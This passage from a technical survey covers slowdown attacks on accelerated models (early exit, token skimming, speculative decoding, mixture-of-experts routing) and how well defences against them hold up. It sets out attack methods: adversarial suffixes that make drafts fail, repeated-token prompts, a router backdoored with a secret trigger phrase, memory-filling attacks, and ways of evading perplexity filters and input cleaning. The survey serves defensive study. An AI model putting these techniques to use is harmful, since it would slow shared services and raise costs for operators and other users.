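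*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) samples the GPU's energy total and the processor and memory energy counters (RAPL) ten times a second, and the server's own power sensors once a second. Subtracting GPU, processor and memory energy from the server's total gives the energy used by the fans and remaining parts or lost in power conversion. In tests by Barba Roque and colleagues, processor power stayed nearly constant, so processor energy depended only on running time. An attack that mainly causes waiting can therefore add energy use that a GPU sensor does not measure.

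A meter between the server and the wall socket measures the power drawn by the whole server. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated meter on all four power supplies of a server with four H100s. Such meters are accurate, but *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that they need dedicated equipment and are hard to extend to a large cluster. A practical compromise is to check the built-in sensors against a wall meter on one server and use only the sensors on the rest.

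### What a sound experiment needs

A slowdown experiment should include the model without acceleration, run on the same hardware with the same software and batch size. This comparison shows how much the acceleration saves on clean inputs and how much of that saving the attack removes. In DeSparsify, it showed that ATS made the model slower even without the attack. The unaccelerated model must be as well optimised as the accelerated one, or the speed-up on clean inputs will look too large, as it probably does in Mistletoe. Studies that rank several acceleration methods by vulnerability should first set the methods to save the same amount on clean inputs.

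Comparing an attack with random changes of the same size and type, such as the random suffixes in the ADSD and Speedbump tests, shows how much of the effect comes from the attack's search.

In text generation, resource use per token and output length need separate measurements. Vellaisamy and colleagues disabled the end-of-answer signal, so every run in their main energy tests produced a set number of tokens. An attack study could do the same to measure resource use per token, then let answers end normally to see whether their length changes. Energy per token alone can be misleading. When the billion-parameter Llama model wrote 512 tokens per answer instead of 10, with 16 long prompts in a batch, energy per token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules while total energy rose from 1,190 to 5,930 joules.

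Every measurement of added computation, time or energy should be reported with the model's accuracy on the same altered inputs, since a slowdown that ruins the answers is easier to notice. The attacker's search effort should be reported too. No-Skim took about 3 to 61 seconds per text, depending on the method and the number of altered words. If the target takes 10 milliseconds to label a text and a 40-second search adds 47% to that time, the attacker would have to send the altered text about 8,500 times before the added computing time equalled the search time.

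Energy readings also vary from run to run. Barba Roque and colleagues measured each model 20 times, in random order with pauses in between, and reported the median.

### How the main studies compare

| Attack and study | Cost measured | Unaccelerated reference | Random control | Quality measured | Attacker's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSloth, Hong and colleagues | Efficacy, estimated delay | Part of the efficacy score | Yes | Accuracy | About 2 milliseconds per image |
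| WAFFLE, Coalson and colleagues | Efficacy, GPU time for DeeBERT | Part of the efficacy score | Accuracy attacks instead | Accuracy | A new search for each text |
| No-Skim, Zhang and colleagues | Token ratio | Part of the ratio | No | Accuracy | 3 to 61 seconds per text |
| DeSparsify, Yehezkel and colleagues | Token ratio, FLOPs; for ATS also memory, time and energy | Yes | Yes | Accuracy | About 15 seconds per image for ATS |
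| Mistletoe, Sun and colleagues | Accepted length, speed-up | Yes, but timings doubtful | Partial | Perplexity | A new search for each prompt |
| ADSD, Wang and colleagues | Time per answer, tokens per second and per pass | Clean speculative decoding instead | Yes | Accuracy | One search on ten problems |
| Speedbump, Jones and colleagues | Target passes and GPU time per token | Yes | Yes | Accuracy, ROUGE-L | Up to about 614,000 evaluations per suffix |

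Speedbump has the strongest design for text generation because it measures resource use per token against ordinary decoding and includes random suffixes. No-Skim's measure is the least closely tied to actual resource use. A ratio of 1 represents the model without skimming, but does not show how long that model takes to run.

Coalson and colleagues call WAFFLE "hardware-agnostic", in contrast to sponge examples. The term is accurate for the number of layers a text passes through, but the time and energy per layer still depend on the machine and its load.

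DeSparsify is the only attack in the table with energy measurements, and it has them only for ATS. Dividing its energy figures by its running times gives a power draw of 208 watts for ordinary images, 333 watts for altered ones and 277 watts for the model without pruning. The GPU would therefore draw a fifth more power on altered images than with the full model, although the altered images require less arithmetic and take longer, which is another reason to doubt the energy figures. Sampling error is a plausible cause, because each image takes about 13 milliseconds and that type of GPU updates its power reading only every 100 milliseconds.

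Shumailov and colleagues measured energy for sponge examples, and Rathnasuriya and Yang measured it for the translation attack, but most of the extra energy in those language tests came from longer token sequences. For attacks that stop a language model from skimming tokens, exiting early or accepting drafts, the published evidence consists of proxies and running times, so any figure in joules is an extrapolation.

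## How slow requests affect everyone on a shared service

Most of the slowdowns described so far come from tests that timed altered inputs on their own. On a shared service, a slowed request also takes GPU time and memory from other users. How much it takes depends on which acceleration methods the service uses, how it batches requests, and how close it is to capacity.

### Which methods are in use

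vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source serving engines, the software that receives requests, groups them and runs the model. Both offer speculative decoding. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding*, a page of its documentation, lists separate draft models, EAGLE, methods that copy earlier text, and multi-token prediction, in which the model comes with extra heads that guess later tokens. SGLang's *Speculative Decoding* describes a similar choice. Neither engine drafts tokens until the operator selects a method, so running vLLM does not by itself expose a service to rejection attacks.

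Some large developers build drafting into their models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses DSpark in online serving. Cheng, Yu and colleagues introduced DSpark in *DSpark* (2026). It drafts several tokens at once and sets how many to check for each request.

Early exit and token skimming are poorly suited to these engines. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) explains that the engines treat the model as a black box that runs the same pass for every active request. Methods that treat tokens differently have to work around this. *WIDE* (2026), which lets each token use a different part of a layer, relies on custom GPU kernels to turn the skipped work into speed. Early exit and skimming for text generators appear to remain mainly in research, although a company could run a skimming classifier on its own software.

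### How requests share a pass

*Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with SLA Guarantees* (2025) describes continuous batching, the default in both engines. The engine runs one decoding step for all active requests together, then removes finished requests from the batch and adds waiting ones. A short request can therefore leave the batch without waiting for a long one to finish.

Batching is efficient because one read of the model's parameters serves every request in the batch. In *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025) found that a step of Llama 2 70B on a recent NVIDIA GPU took 25.4 milliseconds with 16 requests and 28.1 milliseconds with 47.

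Sharing a batch also undermines early exit, because a step can skip reading the deep layers' parameters only if every token in the batch exits. If each token exits with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all the tokens in a batch of 16 requests exit in 0.9^16, or 18.5%, of steps. In a batch of 64, the figure is 0.1%. One hostile request that never exits reduces both figures to zero. This matters more in the smaller batch, where 15 other users lose the saving, because the larger batch saved almost nothing to begin with.

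An engine could instead apply the majority's exit decision to the whole batch, but accuracy drops sharply. On GSM8K, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model with early exit scored 21.6% when requests exited independently and 3.2% under majority rule. DREX holds tokens that need the deep layers, then runs those layers once for tokens collected over several steps. With simulated exits, it decoded about 2.2 times as fast as the full model. A hostile request would probably delay mainly itself under this design, because extra tokens add little time to a deep pass until the GPU runs short of arithmetic capacity. However, the DREX tests did not include hostile inputs.

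In speculative decoding, each request contributes its own drafts to the shared pass. With 64 requests and three drafts each, the target processes 64 × 4 = 256 positions. With a fixed draft length, this number is the same whether the target accepts or rejects the drafts, so a hostile request doesn't lengthen any single pass, but it needs more passes to finish. If its mean accepted length falls from 2.4 to 1.2, it stays in the batch for twice as many passes, occupying computation and cache memory that another request could have used. Other users barely notice this on a lightly loaded GPU, but on a busy one the batch grows or new requests have to wait.

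### How much speed-up survives in large batches

When a GPU is processing only one request, it has arithmetic capacity to spare, so checking drafts adds almost no time. vLLM (2026) explains in a post on its DSpark support that in a batch of 256, draft tokens compete with real tokens for the same capacity, so enough rejections lower the throughput of the whole service.

*Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on H100 GPUs with the engines' usual optimisations switched on. Speed-up means tokens per second relative to the same engine without drafting. The first three rows use EAGLE with three drafts in a chain, and the last uses a tree of 21 drafts.

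| Model and task | Speed-up with one request | Speed-up in a larger batch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1.73 | 1.21 (128 requests) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1.68 | 1.61 (32 requests) |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 1.96 | 1.72 (32 requests) |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K, draft tree | 1.85 | below 1 (64 requests) |

Drafting saves less time in the larger batches, so an attacker has less to remove, but failed drafts waste more time. The tree in the last row had a mean accepted length of 2.92. Since its speed-up was below 1 with 64 requests, each cycle took more than 2.92 times as long as an ordinary decoding step. If every draft in that batch failed, each cycle would yield one token per request, and decoding would run at about a third of its ordinary speed. With a single request, a cycle takes only 2.92/1.85, or 1.6, ordinary steps, so decoding would still run at 63% of its ordinary speed if every draft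 failed. Few attackers could make a whole batch fail, but the calculation shows why wide draft trees are risky on a busy service.

Other studies found different break-even points. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested a coding agent on Qwen3 8B and found a speed-up of more than 2.5 times with one request, but a slowdown once the maximum batch size exceeded 32. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gained more from drafting in large batches than in small ones, while the much larger Llama 4 Maverick gained less. Context length also matters because, with long contexts, attention spends so much time reading the cache that arithmetic capacity stays free even in large batches.

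Engines can shorten their drafts as load rises. vLLM's *Dynamic speculative decoding* describes a setting that picks the draft length based on the batch size. SGLang's *Adaptive speculative decoding* describes a similar option whose default settings stop drafting at 64 or more requests. If drafting is off at peak load, when spare capacity is scarcest, a rejection attack has no drafts to target.

SGLang's option also follows the average number of accepted drafts across the batch, so one user's rejections could directly affect the others. Suppose 16 requests each have two drafts accepted per cycle. If four of them are replaced by hostile requests that have none accepted, the average falls to 1.5. If that is low enough for the engine to choose shorter drafts, the other 12 requests lose part of their speed-up, although the engine also wastes less work on the hostile ones.

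DSpark uses the drafter's confidence to set how many tokens to check for each request. In a mixed batch in LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026), the engine checked an average of 5.24 tokens per step for GSM8K problems, 3.78 for harder chat questions and 2.91 for poetry. It would presumably check few tokens for hostile text too, provided that the drafter's confidence fell along with the acceptance rate. An attacker who made the drafter give high confidence to wrong tokens could still make the engine check many tokens and then reject them. The three published attacks on speculative decoding did not target DSpark.

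### A capacity example

Suppose a service runs at 80% load, meaning requests use 80% of its capacity. An attacker then makes a tenth of the requests take 2.2 times as much work, the upper limit for the BERT model in the main No-Skim test. As calculated earlier, that adds 12% to the total work, so the load rises to 0.8 × 1.12, or about 90%.

A simple model of continuous batching is a server that divides a fixed total speed equally among its current requests. If requests arrive at random and independently of one another, the mean response time is

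T = S / (1 − ρ),

where S is the time the request would take on an empty server and ρ is the load. An ordinary request that needs one second alone takes 1/0.2 = 5 seconds at 80% load and 1/0.104 = 9.6 seconds after the attack. A hostile request takes 21 seconds. Averaged over all requests, the response time rises from 5 to 10.8 seconds, so it roughly doubles, and most of those who wait have sent nothing unusual.

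The result depends heavily on how full the service was and on how many requests carry the attack.

| Load before | Share of costly requests | Load after | Mean time for an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 56% | 2.0 → 2.3 seconds |
| 80% | 1% | 81% | 5.0 → 5.3 seconds |
| 80% | 10% | 90% | 5.0 → 9.6 seconds |
| 80% | 20% | 99% | 5.0 → 125 seconds |
| 90% | 10% | 101% | 10 seconds → grows without limit |

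The factor of 2.2 is also a worst case. No-Skim's strongest attack on that model raised the token ratio by 47%. If the work per request rose by the same percentage, the load would reach 84% and an ordinary request would take 6.2 seconds.

In the example, hostile requests replace a tenth of the normal traffic. If they are added to it instead, the load reaches 97.6% and an ordinary request takes 42 seconds. Adding the same number of ordinary requests would bring the load to 88% and the time to 8.3 seconds. Near full capacity, requests that need more processing slow the service far more than the same number of ordinary ones.

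A real GPU's total speed can rise as it handles more requests. In the Llama 2 70B timings, running nearly three times as many requests together made each step only 11% longer, so slow requests would affect a service with that much spare capacity less than the formula predicts. The formula becomes more realistic once arithmetic or memory is the bottleneck. The formula also leaves out users who give up, requests that the service turns away, and machines that the operator adds.

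### Overloading one GPU

Some attacks target the way a service divides its work among GPUs. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router in each layer sends every token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. Operators often spread the experts over several GPUs, and all the GPUs must finish a layer before any can start the next. If most tokens go to experts on one GPU, the others wait for it.

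Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *RepetitionCurse*, first released in December 2025, that when a prompt repeats one token many times, the router sends almost all of the tokens to the same experts because their internal representations are nearly identical. Mixtral, an open model from 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. On eight GPUs with one expert each, a batch of 16,384 tokens normally gives each GPU about 4,096 token assignments. If every token goes to the same two experts, two GPUs receive 16,384 assignments each, four times the normal number, and the other six receive none.

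The measured delay was smaller because the attack does not affect attention and other steps. Across 13 models on eight GPUs, the time to the first output token rose by 20% to 148% when every request in the batch was hostile, and by 7% to 65% when half were. Mixtral models slowed the most. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, slowed by only 22% on eight GPUs but by 115% on 32. The attacker cannot choose which experts process the repeated token, and in models with many experts, the selected ones are often on different GPUs.

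When a service promises a response within a set time, its slowest requests matter most. Huang and colleagues estimate that if 1% of requests normally miss the deadline, between 1.4% and 13.6% would miss it under attack on eight GPUs.

The researchers also sent 20,000-token prompts to commercial services at a low rate. Repetitive prompts took at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long as normal ones to produce a first token, depending on the model. These figures are the lower ends of confidence intervals, and some still far exceed the laboratory results. Kimi-Linear took at least 4.7 times as long on a commercial service, but never more than 1.67 times as long in the laboratory, even on 32 GPUs. Uneven routing may therefore be only part of the explanation. The commercial tests timed only the researchers' own requests, so they do not show how long other customers waited.

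*Trigger the Straggler* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Load Hijack, an attack that requires the attacker to publish a modified model. The attacker changes only the router's parameters, so that a short secret phrase at the start of a prompt sends the tokens that follow to experts on one GPU. Tokens in text without the phrase still spread across the GPUs. The attack works only if an operator installs the modified model and places its experts where the attacker expects.

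On Mixtral with four GPUs, the phrase sent 94.5% of token assignments to two experts on one GPU, 3.8 times that GPU's fair share. The 99th-percentile time to first token rose to 1.43 times its usual value, and throughput fell to 0.86 times its usual value. RepetitionCurse, without any tampering, delayed the same type of Mixtral model on four GPUs by a larger factor, 1.74, but the two delay figures are not directly comparable because the hardware differed and only the first is a tail measurement. The poisoned-router attack is harder to recognise because an ordinary request follows the phrase, while a prompt made of one repeated token is easy to spot.

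The modified model is easier to detect. Its perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 9.1 to 12.2, so an operator who compared it with the original on such text would probably notice the difference. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests hardly changed.

### Filling the shared memory

The KV caches of all active requests share one pool of GPU memory. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that an attacker can do more harm by filling this pool than by making individual answers long. In their first experiment, half to three-quarters of the requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that traps a model in repetition. Other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer. Continuous batching let these users' requests enter and leave the batch while the long ones ran.

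This protection fails when memory runs out. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the next request does not fit in the free memory, all the requests behind it wait too, even those that would fit. If the active requests outgrow the memory, the engine interrupts one of them and later has to recompute or reload its cache. The Fill and Squeeze attack uses long answers to fill the memory, then small requests to keep it full enough that these interruptions recur. The attacker estimates how full the memory is from how fast the service returns tokens, since each step takes longer as the caches grow.

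The table shows the mean time, in seconds, that ordinary users waited for a first token on a service with one 48-gigabyte GPU. Engorgio, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack are earlier attacks that lengthen answers without regard to the scheduler's state.

| Attack | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
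| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain text | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

Watching the scheduler clearly helps the attacker on the first two models. But long answers evidently also hurt other users once they fill the memory, which weakens the claim that attacks on answer length are largely ineffective against modern services. In the table, ExtendAttack alone raised the wait on Gemma from 0.13 to 10.55 seconds, and on the DeepSeek model it did more harm than the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze at a slightly lower price.

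Each attack run cost between 42 cents and $1.18 at the token prices the researchers assumed. But the target was small and used default settings, with no memory limit per customer. Splitting the model across eight GPUs left enough memory that the attack no longer worked. The attacker also had to train the memory estimator on hardware that matched the target's.

Speculative decoding can make the memory problem worse. Liu, Yu and colleagues calculated that adding a separate 0.6-billion-parameter drafter to Qwen3 8B raises the cache needed per token from 144 to 256 kibibytes. The same pool holds 44% fewer tokens as a result. Rejected drafts would also make a hostile request hold its memory longer. A combined attack could therefore reach the limit with fewer requests, but none of these studies tested one.

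### Longer answers as an alternative

An attacker may not need to defeat an acceleration method. OverThink, a 2025 attack, plants decoy problems in material that a reasoning model reads, so the model spends many extra tokens on them. VLMInferSlow does something similar with images, and CostBomb targets web agents.

The length cap determines whether attacks that lengthen answers do more damage than attacks on acceleration. If an ordinary answer has 200 tokens and the cap is 4,000, lengthening can multiply the number of decoding steps by up to 20. In the earlier worked example of speculative decoding, total failure of the drafts slowed each token by a factor of at most 3.7, so lengthening is the stronger attack under that cap. It may also need no search, because a customer can ask for a long text. With a cap of 400 tokens, lengthening could at most double the number of steps, and attacking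 the drafts would be more effective.

Extra output tokens appear on someone's bill. At $1.50 per million, the price in the Fill and Squeeze tests, 3,800 of them cost about 0.6 cents. But rejected drafts don't lengthen the answer, so a monitor that counts output tokens would miss them.

### Who pays

Pricing determines who pays for the extra GPU time. A provider that charges by the token usually absorbs the cost of an attack on acceleration, because the customer is billed for the same number of tokens. An attack that lengthens answers also raises the bill for whoever pays for the request.

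When a company rents a fixed number of GPUs, slow requests make its users wait longer but don't raise its bill at first. In the capacity example, the company would need 12% more GPUs to bring the load back to 80%. If it had 100 GPUs at an assumed $2 an hour each, the extra 12 would cost about $17,000 a month. A provider that has promised customers a maximum response time may also owe penalties for exceeding it.

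On a phone or laptop, an attack affects only the owner. These devices normally handle one request at a time, and speculative decoding often saves the most time in that case. An attack can therefore take away more of the speed-up there than on a busy server.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, included "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications. The entry covers overloaded services and "denial of wallet", where an attacker runs up the bill of a pay-per-use service. It is much broader than attacks on acceleration, and an attacker can cause either harm with ordinary requests if the service does not limit their number or length.

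## Defences and what they cost

Researchers have tried to protect accelerated models from slowdown attacks by retraining the model, cleaning the input and capping the computation. They have also proposed several ways to detect an attack in progress. Most of these defences reduce either accuracy or the savings from acceleration.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data so that the model learns to treat them like ordinary inputs. Hong and colleagues tried it on their VGG-16 image network with early exits, using CIFAR-10 photographs. In the table, the share of the full computation is 1 minus the network's efficacy.

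| Training | Computation, ordinary images | Computation, DeepSloth images | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, DeepSloth images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23% | 99% | 89% | 13% |
| On an accuracy attack | 39% | 67% | 72% | 70% |
| On DeepSloth images | 26% | 56% | 72% | 67% |

DeepSloth could make the ordinary network do 4.3 times its usual work, but it could make the network trained on DeepSloth images do only 2.2 times its usual work. This protection lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 17 percentage points, and the network remained weak against attacks on accuracy, one of which cut its accuracy to 14%. Training on both kinds of attack raised the network's usual computation back to 39%.

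The results on text were worse. Coalson and colleagues retrained PABEE models on two tasks, RTE and SST-2, and altered a fifth of the texts in each training batch. With a patience of 6, the retrained models had an efficacy of 0.04 on both clean and attacked text, so they ran all 12 layers on practically every text. WAFFLE could not slow them down because they already used as much computation as an ordinary model without exits. WAFFLE still cut the accuracy of the models trained on A2T texts from 81% to 60% on RTE and from 92% to 59% on SST-2.

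Lowering the patience to 2 did not solve the problem. Three of the four models still had an efficacy of 0.13 or less, meaning they exited on average at about layer 11 or later. The fourth reached 0.65, but its accuracy on RTE, a yes-or-no task, was only 53%. Neither figure changed under attack, which suggests the model gave nearly every text the same label.

Gu and colleagues describe a more successful defence against *SlowBERT*. It fine-tunes the model on texts in which about 20% of the words are randomly swapped or replaced with synonyms. The average exit layer under attack fell from 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than on ordinary text, but accuracy fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. Such a test shows lasting protection only if the attacker can search again on the retrained model, since texts found on the old one may no longer work.

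### Cleaning the input

Most WAFFLE texts contain bad grammar, so Coalson and colleagues tested whether correcting it would restore early exits. They asked ChatGPT to fix 50 attacked texts from each of two tasks, then ran the corrected versions through PastFuture models. On MNLI, the average exit moved from layer 11.5 to 7.5, and accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. On QQP, the average exit moved from layer 9.6 to 7.1, and accuracy rose from 56% to 80%. Both averages were then within about a layer of those for clean text, but accuracy stayed well below its clean level of 86% on MNLI and 92% on QQP.

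Grammarly, an automatic grammar checker, barely helped. The average exit stayed at layer 11.5 on one task and moved from 9.6 to 9.5 on the other. The paper appears to have swapped the two tasks' names in this comparison, but this doesn't change the conclusion. A grammar checker may accept a sentence such as "I'll implement him consecutive" or correct it only slightly, while a language model can infer the intended sentence, "I'll make him straight".

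Using a large model to clean a small model's inputs almost never saves energy. For a 50-token text, the four layers saved on MNLI amount to about 2.9 billion FLOPs. A generative model needs roughly two FLOPs per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a cleaner with 8 billion parameters that reads 50 tokens and writes 50 uses about 1,600 billion FLOPs, more than 500 times the saving. The cleaner would break even only if it had at most about 14 million parameters, an eighth of BERT's 110 million, and that assumes every text is hostile. If only one text in ten is hostile, the limit falls to 1.4 million. Cleaning only the texts that fail to exit early does not help much, because the small model has already done most of its computation by then.

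The cleaner adds proportionally less computation when the protected model is much larger. If a one-billion-parameter model rewrites a 500-token prompt before a 70-billion-parameter model writes a 500-token answer, the cleaner adds about 1.4% to the computation. But it has to rewrite the whole prompt before the answer can start, and it may change names, quotations or code that the user wanted to keep. The cleaner also generates text, so an attacker could try to make it produce very long output. The WAFFLE tests did not cover this arrangement.

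Cleaning the images takes far less computation. Gu and colleagues describe DefQ, which changes how a camera's JPEG compression rounds off fine detail so that it removes the patterns DeepSloth adds. With DefQ, more than 85% of attacked images exited early again on three networks. DefQ's designers expected this kind of cleaning to work even against an attacker who knew about it.

In a later study that Gu and colleagues cite, however, attackers defeated all twelve image-cleaning methods tested, including JPEG compression, added noise and random resizing. The target was a small device that sends an image to a server only when its own model has low confidence, and at least 99.8% of attacked images still went to the server after cleaning. The attackers approximated the gradient through each cleaning step and, where the step was random, averaged over many random versions of it. Nobody has run such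 a test on text cleaned by a language model, but an attacker could run the cleaner during the search and keep only the changes that survive it.

### Hard limits on computation

A hard limit holds whether or not anyone recognises the attack. If a layer accepts at most 50 tokens, no wording can make it process 51. But detectors can be evaded. Gu and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb, an attack that makes reasoning models generate very long reasoning, evaded detection in 98.4% to 99.8% of cases, whether the detectors checked the input, the output or both.

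A limit must apply before the computationally heavy step. If an object detector compares thousands of candidate boxes and then reports at most ten, the cap does not reduce the number of comparisons. In a skimming model, the cap therefore has to apply before each layer. A limit on output tokens bounds decoding well, because every token requires a step of the model. It also bounds speculative decoding, where each target pass adds at least one token. If drafting adds 25% to the time of each pass, as in the earlier worked example, a 500-token answer takes at most as long as 625 ordinary decoding steps.

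Yehezkel and colleagues tested a cap on the number of tokens each layer keeps in the image models that DeSparsify attacks. They set each layer's cap to the average number of tokens it kept on a separate set of images. When a layer exceeded its cap, the model dropped either the lowest-scoring tokens or random ones. The table gives billions of FLOPs per image.

| Rule | Ordinary images | Attack, no cap | Attack, lowest-scoring tokens dropped | Attack, random tokens dropped |
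|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | 3.09 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.04 |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.27 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| A-ViT | 3.57 | 4.60 | 3.95 | 3.57 |

Dropping the lowest-scoring tokens removed about nine-tenths of the added computation for ATS and AdaViT, but only 63% for A-ViT. A cap at the average should keep computation close to or below normal on any image, so the A-ViT figure suggests that the tested version did not enforce the cap strictly. Dropping the lowest-scoring tokens left accuracy on ordinary images unchanged or raised it by 0.3 percentage points, while dropping random tokens lowered it by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

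Such small changes can hide a large loss of accuracy on hard inputs. If 5% of images need more tokens than the cap allows, and accuracy on those falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy drops by only two points. The study also does not report accuracy on attacked images with the cap in place. An attacker who knew about the cap could try to make the model drop the informative patches instead, much as CAA does to vision-language models.

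Yehezkel and colleagues also suggest that the choice of skimming rule affects robustness. They argue that AdaViT's decision networks are harder to attack than the single number A-ViT relies on, and that ATS is safer still because its attention scores were not trained for skimming. Their results do not support the claim about ATS, which lost a much larger share of its saving than AdaViT did.

Early-exit models are easy to cap because they already have a classifier at each layer. Suppose a 12-layer model exits at layer 6.5 on average. Forcing every text to exit by layer 9 lowers the worst-case slowdown from 1.8 times to 1.4 times, but texts that would have gone deeper get layer 9's answer. A fixed exit at layer 6 removes the variation but doubles the work for an easy text that would have stopped at layer 3. Fixed token-dropping schedules have a similar drawback, as the Length-Adaptive Transformer's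 poor accuracy on long texts showed.

Operators can set a looser cap to protect more of the hard inputs. TrackShield, which guards software that follows objects through video, caps each matching step at the 99th percentile of its normal load, so only about 1% of ordinary cases exceed the cap. In one test the cap held, but the load still rose in an earlier step that had no cap. Gu and colleagues conclude that capping separate steps does not guarantee a limit on the whole request unless the system also tracks the total.

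To protect models that write long chains of reasoning, PD3F schedules incoming requests and ends excessive output early. It raised a service's capacity under attack by up to 500% across six models. Other methods ask for short answers in the prompt or train the model to be brief, but neither approach sets a maximum length. Conformal Thinking stops reasoning according to a statistical criterion, but its guarantee holds only under stated assumptions. Such guarantees usually require new inputs to resemble the calibration data, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't.

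### Watching the acceptance rate

In speculative decoding, the software already counts how many draft tokens the target model accepts. Wang and colleagues propose comparing the acceptance rate with the usual rate for similar prompts and switching to the target model alone when the rate drops sharply. They have not tested the idea, and Jones and colleagues also leave it to future work.

The earlier worked example, in which each cycle has five drafts and drafting adds 25% to the time of a target pass, shows what the switch would achieve. The table gives the time per output token, using one ordinary decoding step as the unit.

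| Chance that a draft passes | Time with drafting | Time after fallback | Effect of fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (normal) | 0.34 | 1.00 | 2.95 times as long |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.58 times as long |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 20% less time |

If every draft fails, falling back to decoding without drafts cuts the time per token from 1.25 to 1.00 steps. But the service normally needs only 0.34 steps, so decoding still takes almost three times as long as usual. Fallback recovers about 27% of the added time, and the rest remains because the service has lost the speed-up from drafting.

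Switching to decoding without drafts too early slows generation. At a pass rate of 0.5, it would make each token take 58% longer. This mistake would be common with the attacks published so far. Jones and colleagues tested 39 combinations of method, task and attack on the larger Vicuna model under greedy decoding, and none was slower on average than decoding without drafts. When the model sampled its answers, only three of 36 combinations were slower. On a busy GPU, drafting stops saving time at a higher pass rate.

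A better rule would compare the measured speed of drafting with that of ordinary decoding and switch only when drafting is slower. It would not need to detect hostile prompts, since turning drafts off also helps honest users whose text is hard to predict. It could respond quickly if all drafts began to fail. At a pass rate of 0.8, the first draft fails in five successive cycles only 0.03% of the time, and drafting in those cycles takes at most as long as 1.25 target passes. Another option is to make fewer drafts per cycle. At a pass rate of 0.2, one draft per cycle gives a speed-up of 1.14, while five give none.

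Blocking the sender requires much stronger evidence. Jones and colleagues point out that an operator would need a reliable estimate of normal acceptance and enough attacked requests to see a significant drop, and that false alarms would be harmful. Replacing the drafter may not help, since Speedbump-P suffixes work across drafters. Changing the target model weakens them, but the new model may be worse or more expensive.

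Hong and colleagues suggest a similar check for early exit, which would flag users whose inputs go past the early exits unusually often. How well it works depends on the task. In their example of a device that shares its work with a server, few ordinary CIFAR-10 images go past the first exit, so ten in a row would be strong evidence of an attack. On Tiny ImageNet, 67% do, so ten images in a row from an honest user would all go past it about 2% of the time.

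### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as strings of unrelated word fragments. The usual version averages over the whole prompt, so a short suffix has little effect on a long text. If ordinary text has a perplexity of 10 and each suffix token has a probability of 1 in 20,000, adding 20 such tokens to a 50-token prompt raises its perplexity to about 88, which is easy to spot. Adding five to a 1,000-token prompt raises it only to 10.4. Wang and colleagues make this point about ADSD, whose five-token suffix sits in a long prompt that includes worked examples.

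Checking short stretches of text avoids the dilution. In the second case, a window of ten tokens that contains the whole suffix has a perplexity of about 450. But serial numbers, unusual names and fragments of code also have high perplexity, and the extra checks take computation. An attacker can add a term to the search that favours fluent text. Jones and colleagues note that other attacks have evaded perplexity filters this way, but they have not tested it with Speedbump.

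Filters on the answer cannot recover computation already spent, though they could help an operator block later requests. Mistletoe should be easy to detect from its effect on the perplexity of the answers. Sun and colleagues found that answers produced under the attack repeated four-token phrases less often than normal answers, so a filter that looks for repetition would miss it.

### Hiding time and efficiency

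A service can make black-box attacks harder by hiding the figures attackers use to guide their search. The simplest step is not to report how many tokens or layers a request used. This adds no overhead but gives limited protection, since No-Skim also worked with response times alone.

Hiding the response time carries a larger performance penalty. A service could hold every answer until the full computation would have finished. With an early-exit model that normally stops at layer 6.5 of 12, users would wait 1.8 times as long. The operator would still save computation, because the GPU could work on other requests in the meantime. Random delays burden users less, but an attacker can average them out by repeating each request.

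A service that uses speculative decoding reveals the size of each group of accepted tokens, as well as the total time, if it sends each group as soon as it is ready. Gu and colleagues report that researchers used these sizes to identify users' queries with over 90% accuracy, so there is also a privacy reason to hide them. Jones and colleagues warn that an attacker might be able to use the same signal to search for a suffix directly on a live service, though nobody has demonstrated this. A service could hide the sizes by releasing tokens at a steady pace, but this would add some delay.

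No study of these attacks tests concealment as a defence. Concealment would not stop an attacker who runs the search on a private copy of an open-weight model.
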